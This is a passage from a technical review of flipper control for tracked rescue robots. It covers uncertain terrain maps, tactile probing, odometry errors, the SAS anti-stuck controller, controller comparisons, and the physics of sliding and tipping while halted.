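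A robot can also use the two quantities as separate reasons to call for help. With ThriftyDAgger, a method described in the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot asks for human help when a state is novel, meaning several learned controllers disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning the estimated probability of failing the task is high.

The 2016 flipper controller combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number, S. It separates them indirectly, by checking whether any heights are missing from the map. If some are missing, it operates as if measuring them may help; otherwise, it hands control to the operator.

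That check detects only gaps in the map. The forests were trained on a staircase, a pallet and a stack of pallets, so a collapsed ceiling may be unlike anything in the training data even when its map is complete. With no missing tile to touch, the robot would immediately request manual control, just as it would on ground that really is too dangerous. The operator couldn't tell from the request whether the ground is merely unfamiliar, in which case a person may well see a flipper setting that works, or dangerous, in which case it is often more sensible to drive somewhere else.

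### Averaging over missing heights

A decision tree has no way to choose a branch when it has to test a height that the robot has not measured. The forests of Pecka and colleagues follow both branches and average the histograms of the leaves they reach in that tree, weighting each leaf by how common it was in training. They handle missing heights the same way during training, so they can learn from incomplete maps without filling them in first.

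Suppose a tree tests whether one tile is higher than 10 cm, and in 60% of the training samples it was not. The table shows invented values of S for two presets.

| Preset | Tile is low (60%) | Tile is high (40%) | Tile is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-shape | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| L-shape | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The last column is the weighted average, for example 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.63 for the V-shape. If the robot could see the tile, one of the two presets would pass a limit of 0.8 whatever the tile's height, but neither passes while the tile is hidden.

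Averaging also widens the distribution of q. The variance of q is the average variance within the two branches plus the variance between their means, so the distribution widens more when the outcome depends more on the hidden height. Pecka and colleagues also observe more scatter in q when more heights are missing.

It does not follow that S falls for every preset. If the tile is in fact high, hiding it raises the S of the V-shape from 0.15 to 0.63. What falls, on average, is the S of the *best* preset:

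max over c of Σ w(h) · S(c, h) ≤ Σ w(h) · max over c of S(c, h)

where h is the hidden height and w(h) its probability. The left side is the best the robot can do when it has to choose before it knows h, which is 0.69 in the example. The right side is what it could expect if it knew h before choosing, which is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93. The difference is what a measurement of that tile is worth. Where the same preset is best for every possible height, the two sides are equal and touching the tile gains nothing.

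The result depends on the weights, which come from the training obstacles. If the training drives included few holes, the possibility that a hidden tile is a hole gets little weight. Whether a tile is missing also doesn't affect the weights, although it can be informative. Water collects in dips, so a tile that is missing because of a puddle is probably lower than its neighbours.

The older alternative, interpolation, fills each gap with a height estimated from the surrounding tiles and then treats the map as complete. In the example above, interpolating across flat ground would give the tile a low height, so the controller would use the V-shape with an S of 0.95. If the tile were actually high, the true S would be 0.15.

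Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (2026), in *ProTrav*, show how a single best estimate of the surface can make a drop look like safe ground. Their simulated wheeled robot had to cross ground beside a cliff, but its laser scanner measured only part of the cliff, and the estimate continued flat over the unseen drop. Their method instead generates many complete surfaces that fit the measurements, calculates slope, roughness and step height on each one, and combines them into a cost. The planner avoids locations where the mean cost across the surfaces plus 1.645 standard deviations is high.

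They tested each method ten times on each of two routes, with the same planner throughout. Using the single best surface, the robot reached the goal twice on the first route and never on the second. With the full method, it succeeded nine times on both. Using only the mean cost over possible terrains, without the standard deviation, it succeeded eight times on the first route but fell off the cliff in all ten trials on the second. The planner therefore had to penalise the spread as well as the mean on the harder route. This supports using a rule like S > ε, which depends on the whole distribution, rather than choosing by mean value alone. However, the vehicle could avoid danger more easily than a flipper controller can, because it could steer away from the cliff.

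### Hiding parts of the map

Pecka and colleagues tested how well different methods handle missing data by hiding parts of complete maps. They took several hundred recorded states in which a person had labelled every preset as permitted or not. From each state they removed tiles one at a time, starting at the front, until all hundred were gone. This produced tens of thousands of test cases, and in each they checked whether the controller still chose a permitted preset.

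All the methods performed about equally well until 40% of the tiles were hidden, which is the front 80 cm of a 200 cm strip. Pecka and colleagues explain that obstacles in this part are usually far enough away for the V-shape, the preset for flat ground, to be acceptable.

When more than 40% of the heights were missing, interpolation's success rate fell quickly to 40–50%. The methods that average over missing heights kept high success rates, and the regression forests did best. This is partly because interpolation has nothing to work from once the gaps are large, and it reconstructs flat ground when the whole map is hidden. The averaging methods can still use the body's tilt, the flipper angles and the motor currents, which often show that the robot is already on an obstacle.

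The result is good evidence that averaging leads to better choices than interpolation when much of the map is missing. But the tiles disappeared in a fixed order from front to back, while puddles and the shadows behind obstacles leave gaps in other places. The test also scored only the top-ranked preset and did not apply the safety limit. As the two-preset example shows, a controller can rank the right preset first and still give it an S below 0.8. A forest that chose correctly in most cases might therefore have stopped the robot in many of them. The paper does not report how often S passed the limit at each level of hiding, which would show whether this happened.

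### Touching the ground with the arm

Once the robot has stopped, it explores the terrain by touch, one tile at a time. After each touch, the system adds the measured height to the map and recalculates S for all five presets. It continues until S exceeds ε for at least one preset or no missing heights remain. It hands control to the operator only in the second case.

In the method Šalanský and colleagues describe, the arm holds a tool with a wooden stick, which protects its fingers, and lowers it until a sharp rise in the motor currents indicates that the stick has touched the ground. The standard deviation of the measured height is 3 cm. Unfolding the arm, planning the movement, touching the ground and folding the arm again can easily take 45 seconds. At that rate, fifteen separate touches would take more than 11 minutes, and touching all fifty tiles in the front half of the map would take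 more than 37 minutes. Keeping the arm unfolded between touches would save time. Pecka and colleagues admit that the method is slow but consider it worth the time when the robot needs it.

The arm reaches only about 50 cm, so it cannot touch every tile, and it cannot touch the ground under the robot's body. The published procedure continues until no heights are missing, and it does not specify what happens when the remaining ones are out of reach. A working system would presumably have to skip those tiles and call the operator with the map still incomplete.

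A robot can probe nearby ground faster with its flippers than with its arm. In the system of Šalanský and colleagues, which the operator switches on when smoke blocks the sensors' view, the robot first presses its front flippers down until they meet resistance. Software then uses the flipper angles, the body's tilt and readings from a strip of force sensors inside one flipper to estimate the terrain heights in a row of eleven tiles. The robot uses its arm only if the standard deviation of at least one height is still above 6 cm, and then touches the tile with the largest uncertainty.

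A tile's height can be very uncertain and still make no difference to which preset is safe, so the most uncertain tile is not always the most useful one to measure. Pecka and colleagues instead use strategies that pick tiles to help choose a preset.

### Choosing which tile to touch

Pecka and colleagues compare three strategies. The simplest picks a missing tile at random.

Another strategy uses automatic relevance determination, which is available when a Gaussian process replaces the regression forest. A Gaussian process predicts q from the training examples most similar to the current state, and during training it learns how much changing each input affects the prediction. The robot selects the preset with the highest mean q and touches the missing tile that matters most for that preset's prediction. This needs no extra training. However, the order of importance for each preset is fixed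 after training, so a surprising measurement changes the order only if it gives a different preset the highest mean q.

The third strategy learns from practice which tile to touch next. It takes the controller's usual inputs plus a record of which heights are missing, and each action measures one tile. The reward is zero until exploration ends, and then it is 1/n, where n is the number of touches. Finishing after one touch instead of two raises the reward from 0.5 to 1, while finishing after ten instead of eleven raises it by less than 0.01, so the reward strongly favours finding a safe preset within the first few touches.

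Training this strategy on a real arm would take far too long, so Pecka and colleagues hid tiles in recorded maps and revealed a tile's known height when the program "touched" it. They began with thousands of simulated explorations that touched tiles in random order, and used Q-learning to estimate the value of each touch. In every later round, the program followed what it had learned half the time and chose at random the other half, so it kept discovering new orders.

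They then tested all three strategies on recorded maps with the front half hidden, again revealing known heights instead of having the robot touch the terrain. They recorded how the success rate varied with the number of tiles measured.

Regression forests with the learned strategy gave the best results overall. The relevance-based strategy clearly improved on random choice for the type of Gaussian process with the lowest success rates, and slightly for another type that performed better. With fewer than 15 tiles measured, this better Gaussian process also beat the forests with random choice. The learned and relevance-based strategies are hard to compare with each other because Pecka and colleagues ran the first with forests and the second with Gaussian processes. Each can be compared fairly only with random choice on the same model, and both improved on it.

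Real touches would probably help less than simulated ones. A simulated touch reveals a recorded height without the arm's 3 cm error, and Pecka and colleagues do not mention limiting touches to tiles the arm can reach. If the 200 cm strip is centred on the 70 cm long robot, its front half extends from the middle of the body to 65 cm ahead of the robot, and the arm could reach only about half of the fifty hidden tiles.

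Šalanský and colleagues also simulated the arm on more than 300 outdoor terrain profiles. Its measurements reduced the error most in the two tiles beyond the flipper tips, which nothing else could measure directly. *Safe Obstacle Traversal with Incomplete Data*, a thesis from the Czech Technical University, reports physical experiments in which aluminium foil hid part of the terrain from the laser. A real arm touched the hidden ground, and the robot used the completed map to cross it. These experiments show that the method can work on a real robot, but not how often it finds a safe preset or how many touches it needs.

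### What a height measurement leaves out

A complete map still describes only the shape of the ground. *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain* (2025) points out that terrain can look safe to step on and then collapse under the load. The usual precaution is to push on the ground with a known force before trusting it. The Prague robot's arm is poorly suited to this because it can lift only 1.5 kg, so it probably cannot press with a force close to the robot's weight.

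Friction is another property that height does not capture. In a field trial by Zuo and colleagues, a robot started too close to a mound of loose soil, and its planner rated driving up the mound as the best option. The mound's shape was acceptable, but the human supervisor stopped the trial because the soil offered little grip.

Legged robots can test the ground with every step. *Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments Using Proprioceptive Measurements* (Jiang, Liu and Qian, 2025) uses the forces on a robot's legs to estimate which ground is safe and where the known safe area ends. In simulation, the robot extended this area as it walked and reached its goal without vision. A tracked robot could collect similar information from its motor currents and track slip, but only about the ground it is already on.

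For the flipper controller, S can therefore exceed the limit on ground that later gives way. Touching every missing tile may also leave S too low for reasons that a height measurement cannot resolve.

### How often the robot would call the operator

The exploration test does not show how often the system would ask for help, because Pecka and colleagues did not report in how many cases the arm would have measured every missing tile without finding a safe preset. They let the simulated exploration continue after a safe preset had appeared, to see how much the success rate would improve with more touches.

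The drives over real obstacles do not fill this gap. The robot covered more than 775 metres in over 115 minutes, with partly manual and partly automatic flipper control, but without tactile exploration. In the paper's procedure, the robot requests manual flipper control as the last step, but the paper reports no trial in which it did so.

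## Wrong terrain maps and automatic recovery from getting stuck

The safety check can also make the opposite error and pass a configuration that gets the robot stuck or tips it over. The 2016 controller allows for heights missing from the map, but it treats every height in the map as correct. Tactile exploration does not catch a wrong height, because the arm touches only tiles whose height is missing.

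Occasional map errors would do little harm if the controller allowed for them. In the earlier example with one hidden tile, the V-shape had an S of 0.95 if the tile was low and 0.15 if it was high. If the map shows the tile as low but is wrong with probability p, the correct S is 0.95 − 0.80p, which stays above a limit of 0.8 until p reaches about 19%. But the forests have no input for how old or reliable a height is, so they can learn only the average map error in their laboratory training drives.

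### Remembering the ground under the robot

The robot's body hides the ground beneath it, so the map there depends on earlier scans, shifted back as the robot advances. Sensors on the underside could measure that ground directly, but Číhala and colleagues (2026) note that few robots have them and that their resolution is very low.

The size of each shift comes from odometry, a running estimate of the robot's motion based on track rotation or on matching successive laser scans. If the tracks slip by 10% and the odometry estimate is one metre, the robot has moved only 90 cm, so the map places the edge of a kerb 10 cm too far back. That error is a whole tile in the 2016 controller's map, enough to make the front flippers move too early.

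Errors in the robot's motion estimates also distort the scans. The robot moves while its scanner is measuring, so the software corrects each scan for the estimated motion before adding it to the map. Flippers are most useful on loose or stepped ground, where these estimates are worst because the tracks slip and the body pitches and drops so abruptly that its motion can exceed the inertial sensor's range.

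Rouček and colleagues saw these problems underground, where their tracked robots estimated their motion less accurately when climbing vertical obstacles. The robots added scans to the map at the wrong angle or position mostly when they crossed rubble, turned quickly or hit something. Their position errors were largest in height, though on one course the worst error was still under 1%. At 1%, a robot would be only 2 cm off after two metres, about the length of terrain a flipper controller has to keep in memory. A sudden error in the middle of a climb is therefore more dangerous than slow drift over a whole mission.

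Height drift also affects other kinds of robot. *Terrain-Awared LiDAR-Inertial Odometry for Legged-Wheel Robots* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reduces it by fitting a smooth surface to the terrain and constraining the robot's estimated height with that surface. The walking robot in *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) builds a height map from its own footsteps. When a foot lands on a mapped spot, the software uses the stored height to correct the body's estimated height, and it corrects less where there were few earlier contacts. A tracked robot might do something similar with its flippers.

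Fan, Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing*, measured how much bad odometry harms a robot that relies on a remembered map. They simulated a walking robot crossing stepping stones and gaps with either distance sensors in its feet or a map built from six cameras on its body, which filled the cameras' blind zones from memory. When they increased the noise in the robot's velocity estimate to as much as four times the usual training level, success fell much more with the map. They reported drops of 51.7% and 24.3%, apparently for the map and the foot sensors respectively.

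Číhala and colleagues measured the map error of a robot with flippers by comparing its map with a correct one four times a second, covering the ground under the body and up to 1.5 m ahead. The error grew while the robot climbed an obstacle, because the robot had last seen the ground under its body while approaching on the flat. The error shrank on the way down, when the ground ahead came back into view. On a real pallet, the peak error was five times as high as in simulation, and the share of map cells wrong by more than 10 cm was fifteen times as high. An error of 10 cm is most of the height of the 14 cm pallet in the 2016 training set.

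### A log under tall grass

A map can also be wrong without any drift. In another test by Číhala and colleagues, a real robot had to cross a log in tall grass. The laser did not penetrate the grass, so the map showed the top of the grass as the ground and left out the log.

A robot tried to cross a log in grass while a planner that Yuan and colleagues published in 2019 controlled its flippers. The planner treated a gap that the log left in the grass as a drop, so it lowered the front flippers to descend. They slid under the log and the robot got stuck. The robot crossed the log with a controller that used no map and kept the flippers in their default position. This is a single demonstration, but it shows a failure that a check for missing heights would not detect, because a map of the top of the grass can have no heights missing.

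*Seeing Through the Grass* (2023) presents a filter that recognises plants in laser data and estimates the ground beneath them that would support the robot. In a meadow, the planner found no route on the unfiltered map because the ground looked impassable, but the filtered map showed it as passable. The filter corrected a false alarm, but it would probably not reveal a log that the laser had not measured at all.

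### Levelling and digging without a map

Číhala and colleagues presented the controller that crossed the log, Stabilizing Anti-Stuck (SAS), in October 2026. Twenty times a second, SAS reads the body's roll and pitch, the four flipper angles, the commanded speed and a signal that shows whether the robot is moving. It then sets each flipper's speed by adding two terms, one that keeps the body level and one that frees the robot when it is stuck.

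The levelling term is a proportional-integral controller, which responds both to the current tilt and to tilt that has persisted. For pitch, the command is

u = K_P · e + K_I · I

where e is the difference between the desired pitch (zero) and the measured pitch, I is the sum of that difference over time, up to a limit, and the two K values set the strength of each response. Roll has a command of the same form. If the nose is too high, the front flippers move up and the rear ones push down. If the robot leans to the right, the right flippers push down and the left ones move up.

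SAS treats the robot as stuck when the commanded speed is above 0.1 m/s while the motion signal is below 2 mm. This signal is the standard deviation, over the last half second, of the robot's horizontal distance from the origin of its position estimate. For a robot driving straight away from that origin at a steady speed, 2 mm corresponds to about 1.4 cm/s. The position comes from matching laser scans, because track rotation would show movement even if the tracks were spinning without grip. Errors do not build up in the signal because each value depends only on the last half second.

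As printed, the formula would make SAS treat some moving robots as stuck. A robot moving at right angles to the line back to the origin hardly changes its distance from the origin. At 0.25 m/s and 5 m from the origin, that distance would change by less than 2 mm in half a second. This would not have mattered on the straight test courses.

When the robot is stuck, SAS "digs" by driving all four flippers down to lift the body. If eight seconds of continuous digging do not free the robot, SAS raises the flippers for 2.5 seconds and may then dig again. Without this reset, a robot whose flippers had reached their lowest position could stay stuck forever. The published rule has no limit on the number of attempts and no step for calling the operator.

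Digging can conflict with levelling. If a robot is stuck with its nose in the air, pushing the front flippers down would raise the nose further. SAS therefore limits a flipper's digging speed to half its levelling speed when the two have opposite directions, so digging can slow the levelling movement but cannot reverse it. For example, if the levelling speed of a front flipper is 0.6 rad/s upward and its digging speed is 2 rad/s downward, SAS cuts the digging speed to 0.3 rad/s and the flipper still rises at 0.3 rad/s. At the rear, levelling and digging both push the flippers down, so they move at their maximum of 1 rad/s. The limit does not apply when the levelling speed is below 0.05 rad/s, so that sensor noise on a level robot cannot block digging.

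### Thirteen controllers on the same obstacles

Číhala and colleagues compared SAS with twelve controllers that use maps, all on a four-track robot. In simulation, each controller drove ten times at 0.6 m/s over a course of twelve obstacles, including pallets, stacked boxes, planks and a staircase. On the real robot, each controller crossed a single pallet ten times at 0.25 m/s. They tested every controller with a correct map and position, and again with a map and position that the robot estimated from its own sensors. For comparison, an expert also drove the robot and controlled the flippers manually, either adjusting them freely or choosing from presets.

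The traversal quality score runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of separate scores for shock, body tilt and ground clearance. Shock and tilt use the formula

N(x) = 2 − 2 / (1 + e^(−x/x̂))

where x is the measurement and x̂ a reference value. For tilt the reference is 25°, so a level robot scores 1 and a robot tilted by 25° scores 0.54. The software divides the drive into 25 cm stretches and keeps the worst score in each, so a brief jolt counts even on a long obstacle.

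The table gives the results for some of the controllers. The last column is the share of the simulated obstacle distance covered while an automatic dig was moving the flippers. Manual runs used no map, so they have only one score per course.

| Flipper control | Simulation, correct map | Simulation, robot's map | Pallet, correct map | Pallet, robot's map | Digging in simulation (correct / robot's map) |
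|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, free angles | – | 0.888 | – | 0.810 | – |
| Manual, presets | – | 0.846 | – | 0.810 | – |
| SAS | 0.837 | 0.817 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| Yuan's planner | 0.828 | 0.803 | 0.710 | 0.721 | 11.3% / 8.8% |
| Planner using Oehler and von Stryk's poses | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.651 | 10.2% / 7.6% |
| Constrained REPS | 0.808 | 0.792 | 0.642 | 0.640 | 10.0% / 10.3% |
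| C-TRAC | 0.821 | 0.752 | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.0% / 7.5% |

In simulation, SAS had the best score of any automatic controller with either map. On the real pallet, no automatic controller scored above 0.72, while the expert scored 0.81. The expert's advantage in simulation came almost entirely from keeping the body clear of the ground. SAS does this poorly on the real pallet because it cannot see the terrain ahead and can raise the body only once the obstacle is under it. However, the expert watched the robot from outside, which the operator of a robot in a collapsed building cannot do.

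These results are weaker evidence against maps than the log test is. In simulation, every controller scored lower with the robot's own map, by between 0.008 and 0.069. SAS lost 0.020 because its motion signal comes from the same laser odometry. Seven of the twelve map-based controllers lost less. The researchers restarted the mapping software before each obstacle, which gave the map little time to drift, so they call the measured loss a lower bound. The map-based controllers might do much worse on a long drive over rubble, but nobody has tested this.

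The ranking on the pallet is also uncertain. SAS's score differed by 0.023 between its two sets of ten crossings, and the robot dug for 15.3% of the distance in one set and 1.3% in the other. So SAS's second place with the robot's own map, 0.018 behind Yuan's planner, could easily be due to chance. The team was also comparing its own controller with rivals, most of which it had to adapt to a four-track robot, and it rebuilt seven of the twelve from published descriptions.

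When any of the other controllers stalled, SAS took over the flippers and dug until the robot moved again. Most controllers needed this help for 7–15% of the distance over the simulated obstacles. Every controller therefore completed every obstacle, so the study cannot show which would have failed without SAS. The scores of controllers that often stalled also partly reflect SAS's digging.

Like the 2016 controller, one of the other controllers can find that no preset passes. Číhala and colleagues built it by adding a step to Oehler and von Stryk's published pose-prediction software. The step compares 43 flipper configurations and picks the one with the highest stability margin. If none is stable, the flippers hold their current position while the driving program keeps commanding the robot forward, and if the robot stalls, SAS digs. The researchers do not report how often no configuration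 was stable.

For this planner, the share of distance with digging fell from 10.2% with the correct map to 7.6% with the robot's own map. Číhala and colleagues attribute this to noise in the map, which made the flippers move and sometimes got the robot across. Holding the flippers still is therefore a poor response if the robot keeps driving. The drop also suggests that some stalls came from the planner's caution or its model of the robot, since another flipper position worked.

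### Robots that get stuck again

SAS's digging follows an earlier anti-stuck routine that also pushes all four flippers down when the robot stalls. Azayev and Zimmermann (2022) describe that routine in *Autonomous State-Based Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots in Urban Environments*, where they also built the learned state machine that switches among seven flipper shapes. They trained the switching on several minutes of human demonstrations in simulation, and it then worked on a similar real robot without further training. A team used part of the system in the Subterranean Challenge, where it spared the operator from controlling the flippers manually and helped robots explore more of the course by climbing stairs.

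In their 2025 comparison of manual and automatic control, Číhala and colleagues found that an operator who could only choose among five presets failed on five of thirteen simulated obstacles, several of them tilted pallets partly buried in the ground. With the same presets plus the anti-stuck routine, the operator got across them.

They also found two faults. The routine cannot start until the robot is stuck, which usually means its belly has already hit the ground. And as soon as the robot is free, control returns to the program that got it stuck, which may lower the body onto the same obstacle again, as happened on three of the buried-pallet obstacles. The program keeps no record of its failures, so if the map and the robot's position have hardly changed, it will probably choose the same flipper shape.

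SAS reduces this problem but may not remove it. Its levelling term stays active during and after a dig, and it has no map that could lead it back to the same wrong shape. But once the robot moves again, SAS starts raising the flippers, which can put the belly back on the obstacle. The 2026 study reports that SAS recovered from every stall, but does not report how many separate digs each obstacle took.

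### Flippers that adapt by pressing

A controller can also respond to unseen ground before the robot gets stuck. In *Semi-autonomous Flippers Control to Assist a Crawler Robot* (Michikawa and Matsuno, 2025), the operator sets one target angle for all four flippers, and the motors press the flippers towards it with limited torque. Where the ground pushes back harder than the motor can press, the flipper gives way, so each one settles against the terrain. The robot, FUHGA3, crossed rough terrain well with simple commands. Because the flippers move independently, they also help keep the robot from tipping sideways.

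This needs no terrain sensors, so grass and odometry errors cannot affect it. Rouček and colleagues likewise had their flippers press down lightly, because they considered this safer than matching a height map that might be wrong. But neither method plans ahead, so a person or program still has to raise the flippers before the robot reaches a tall step. In Michikawa and Matsuno's system, the operator does this with only one control beyond speed and steering.

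Many developers still prefer a map because it lets the robot prepare. For example, the controller in *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plans flipper movements about a second ahead from a height map extracted before the drive. Číhala and colleagues propose using a map-based controller while the map is trustworthy and SAS when it is not.

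The walking-robot controller in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) combines an elevation map with body sensing and relies on body sensing alone when the map is unreliable. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains an explicit switch that cuts off the camera data when a reliability score drops below 0.5 and restores them only once the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching. In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot with this switch crossed slopes, stairs and rough ground in 95–100% of trials, compared with 73–96% for a version without the switch.

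That test left out gaps and high platforms because a robot cannot prepare for them without seeing them. A switch of this kind also has to detect bad data, which is easier when a lens is covered than in tall grass, where the laser gives clear measurements of the grass instead of the ground.

### Digging instead of calling the operator

An automatic dig is a good first response when a robot is hung up on an ordinary obstacle. The 2026 simulations covered more than 3,000 crossings (thirteen controllers, two maps, ten runs and twelve obstacles), and digging freed the robot every time it got stuck. Calling the operator for each stall would have interrupted the drive many times unnecessarily.

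A robot can tip over while it is still moving. The stuck test does not react to this, so only the levelling term can respond. At the maximum speed of 1 rad/s, a flipper takes about 0.8 seconds to swing through 45°, and a robot driving at 0.6 m/s covers almost half a metre in that time. If the robot is already sliding off an edge, the flipper may arrive too late. A prediction such as S can stop the robot before it reaches the edge if the map shows the edge.

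Digging is also less promising on loose ground. *Escape Without a Recipe* (Promit, Chakma and colleagues, 2026) simulated a Mars rover with its wheels buried in sand and tested ten scripted escape manoeuvres. Driving forward freed the rover in all 16 trials when the wheels were buried to a depth of one wheel radius, but in none at twice that depth. At the greater depth, the best script worked in 7 of 32 trials, while a controller that learned its own movements escaped in 62.5% on average. A robot with flippers has other ways to lift itself, but its tracks keep turning while SAS digs, which could bury it further in soft soil.

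Backing out may then be better. Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*, trained a four-legged robot with wheels to return to firm ground when a wheel loses support. The method uses only joint and inertial sensors, and it worked on a real robot in four artificial collapses. Its developers warn that the robot can mistake an ordinary downward step for a collapse, so it might refuse ground it could cross.

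The operator is still needed when these routines fail. One failed cycle of digging and resetting in SAS takes 10.5 seconds, so a robot could make three attempts in about half a minute before handing control to the operator. This limit would detect a robot that never gets free, but not one that repeatedly gets free and drives back onto the same obstacle, because each brief escape ends the dig. To detect that, the controller would have to count digs over a stretch of ground.

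The stuck test does not interfere with a stop that the safety check triggers, because the commanded speed is then zero and SAS does not dig. However, digging is a large flipper movement for which nobody has calculated an S. When the robot is balanced near an edge, its only protection is the rule that digging may not reverse levelling.

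## Stopping the robot

When no preset passes the safety limit, the 2016 controller stops the robot before it uses the arm or calls the operator. Stopping only helps if the robot can stay there safely, perhaps for many minutes, which may not be possible on a steep slope or at an edge.

### What each part does during a halt

The tracks stop when their commanded speed drops to zero. Depending on the drive, the motors can then hold them in place by resisting movement, which uses power and produces heat. A mechanical brake, or a gearbox that the load cannot turn backwards, holds the tracks without power. If the robot has none of these, the tracks can turn freely and it may roll downhill.

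The flippers have to keep working because they often carry part of the robot's weight. In the 2016 system, the current limit on each flipper motor determines how much load the flipper can hold. Suppose a force of 50 newtons presses on a flipper 30 cm from its joint. Holding the flipper takes 15 newton-metres of torque, so if the current limit allows only 12, the flipper turns until the load shifts elsewhere. A low limit helps a moving robot settle onto uneven ground, but a high one is probably better when the robot must stand still.

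Pecka and colleagues' robot keeps its arm folded in a "transport" position whenever it moves. Unfolding the arm to touch the ground changes the robot's balance. The robot cannot drive away until the arm has folded again. The controller's inputs do not include the arm's position, so S does not cover a halted robot with its arm extended.

Beck, Valls Miró and Dissanayake (2009), in *Trajectory Optimisation for Increased Stability of Mobile Robots Operating in Uneven Terrains*, simulated a planner that chose a Packbot's arm and flipper angles to keep it stable along an uneven path. The planner preferred to keep the arm upright, which gave the operator's camera a better view, but moved it by up to about 45° where the robot needed a lower centre of mass. It also rejected any posture with a stability margin below 0.2, where 1 is the margin on level ground with the arm folded. This reserve was meant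 to cover sudden movements and errors in the model. A similar check before the arm unfolds would make tactile exploration safer on a slope.

### Sliding and tipping on a slope

A robot with locked tracks slides when the part of its weight that pulls it downhill exceeds the available friction. It tips when its centre of mass passes over its lower end. For a slope of angle α, the two limits are

α_slip = arctan(μ)

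α_tip = arctan(ℓ / h)

where μ is the friction coefficient between tracks and ground, ℓ is half the robot's length and h is the height of its centre of mass, which lies midway along the body. The robot's weight cancels out of both formulas.

The table uses the 20 kg robot from the earlier stability example, with ℓ = 0.30 m. The friction values and the effect of the arm are illustrative.

| Situation | μ | h | Slides above | Tips above |
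|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete ramp | 0.8 | 0.20 m | 38.7° | 56.3° |
| Wet or dusty ramp | 0.4 | 0.20 m | 21.8° | 56.3° |
| Dry concrete ramp, arm raised | 0.8 | 0.35 m | 38.7° | 40.6° |
| Tracks hooked on step edges | equivalent to 2.0 | 0.20 m | 63.4° | 56.3° |

With its arm folded, this robot slides before it tips unless the friction coefficient μ exceeds 1.5, which is unlikely on a plain surface. On stairs, the track ridges hook onto the step edges and prevent sliding, so tipping is the main danger.

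Braking downhill makes both limits stricter. On a 30° slope, the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.58 to stand still. To slow down at 1 m/s², it needs 0.70, the same as for standing still on a 35° slope. With a coefficient of 0.65, it could stand on the 30° slope but would skid if it braked that hard. A gentler stop would be safer if there is room for one.

A stationary robot can also start to slide later. Friction is usually lower once two surfaces are moving against each other. Suppose the coefficient of friction is 0.8 at rest and 0.6 in motion, and the robot stands on a 35° slope. It holds, but if a jolt set it sliding, it would accelerate at about 0.8 m/s². It would travel 40 cm in the first second and 1.6 m in two, probably before an operator could react.

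The arm could help start such a slide. On a 35° slope, friction can hold this robot with about 16 newtons to spare. If the arm pressed at right angles to the slope with 15 newtons, it would take some weight off the tracks and reduce that margin to about 4 newtons, ignoring any grip at the tip of the arm.

Rubble can also settle under a standing robot, especially during a long tactile exploration. The new S after each touch could account for a change in tilt, but touches may be 45 seconds apart. The inertial unit measures tilt continuously, and a change while the tracks and arm are still would mean that the ground is moving or a flipper is yielding. If the example robot's rear flippers yielded completely on a 30° slope, its stability margin would fall from 52 to 14.

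### Crossings that cannot be paused

Some obstacles have a point where the robot cannot stand. Magid, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Controlled Balance Losing in Random Step Environment for Path Planning*, using Kenaf, a 58 cm long tracked robot. They removed its flippers and drove it over wooden blocks of different heights.

When Kenaf drives off a block, it tips from level to nose-down once its centre of mass reaches the edge. Without flippers, it has no stable posture in between. It also tips forward at the top of a climb, from nose-up to level, so crossing a barrier involves losing balance twice. Magid and colleagues planned for the robot to lose balance at these points, because a robot that avoided doing so could not climb obstacles.

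Setting the track speed to zero cannot stop the robot once it is falling. An operator would not have time to help either. In the 2016 tests by Pecka and colleagues, manually changing the flipper configuration took about a second, and the robot had to stand still during the change.

Stopping just short of the edge is also risky. Magid and colleagues note that as the robot approaches the edge, its posture looks the same to an observer while its balance gets steadily worse. An operator who takes over there may see a level robot on the screen and not realise that a small flipper or arm movement could tip it over.

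Flippers can allow the robot to pause during some of these crossings, because a front pair lowered in time can support it partway down. The drop must be within their reach, and the motors must be strong enough to carry the load.

### Checking the crossing in advance

The planner of Magid and colleagues checks the whole transition beforehand because the robot cannot stop during the fall. The robot may still overturn while moving between two neighboring postures on the path, even if both are stable.

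The planner forbids losing balance while turning. If the robot would lose balance at any other time, the planner compares the heights of its contact points before and after the fall. It treats a change of up to 9 cm as safe, avoids changes between 9 and 18 cm where it can, and rules out anything larger because the impact would destroy the sensors.

The planner also allows for imprecise driving. In 28 test drives of just over a metre, Kenaf drifted sideways by no more than 2 cm in 27 and by 7.7 cm in the other. The planner therefore shifts the predicted postures 2 cm to the left and right. If both shifts change the posture, it rejects the crossing, because an operator could not follow the path precisely enough.

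The approach angle also affects the risk of overturning. On a barrier designed to make overturning easy, Kenaf nearly overturned when it descended at 75° or less to the edge (90° is straight across). The researchers therefore allowed descents only between 80° and 100°. They allowed climbs at 40–80° and at 90°.

In a simulation of more than six million pairs of neighbouring postures, 1.34% involved a loss of balance. Nearly all of these were ordinary ones at the top of a climb or the start of a descent, so a planner can forbid most of the unusual ones and still find a route across the terrain.

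Real crossings were less predictable. Magid and colleagues repeated one unusual crossing 16 times, and in five runs momentum carried Kenaf past both a loss of balance and the climb that should have followed. Their method also assumes rigid ground that isn't slippery, so wet or loose rubble would need a larger safety margin.

### Moving only with a safe way to stop

The robot has to decide whether to cross an edge while it still has room to stop. At 0.4 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², it needs 18 cm to stop. Allowing for a map error of 10 cm raises this to 28 cm. The centre of mass of the example robot is 30 cm behind its front end, so the robot must decide by the time the front of its body is 2 cm past the edge.

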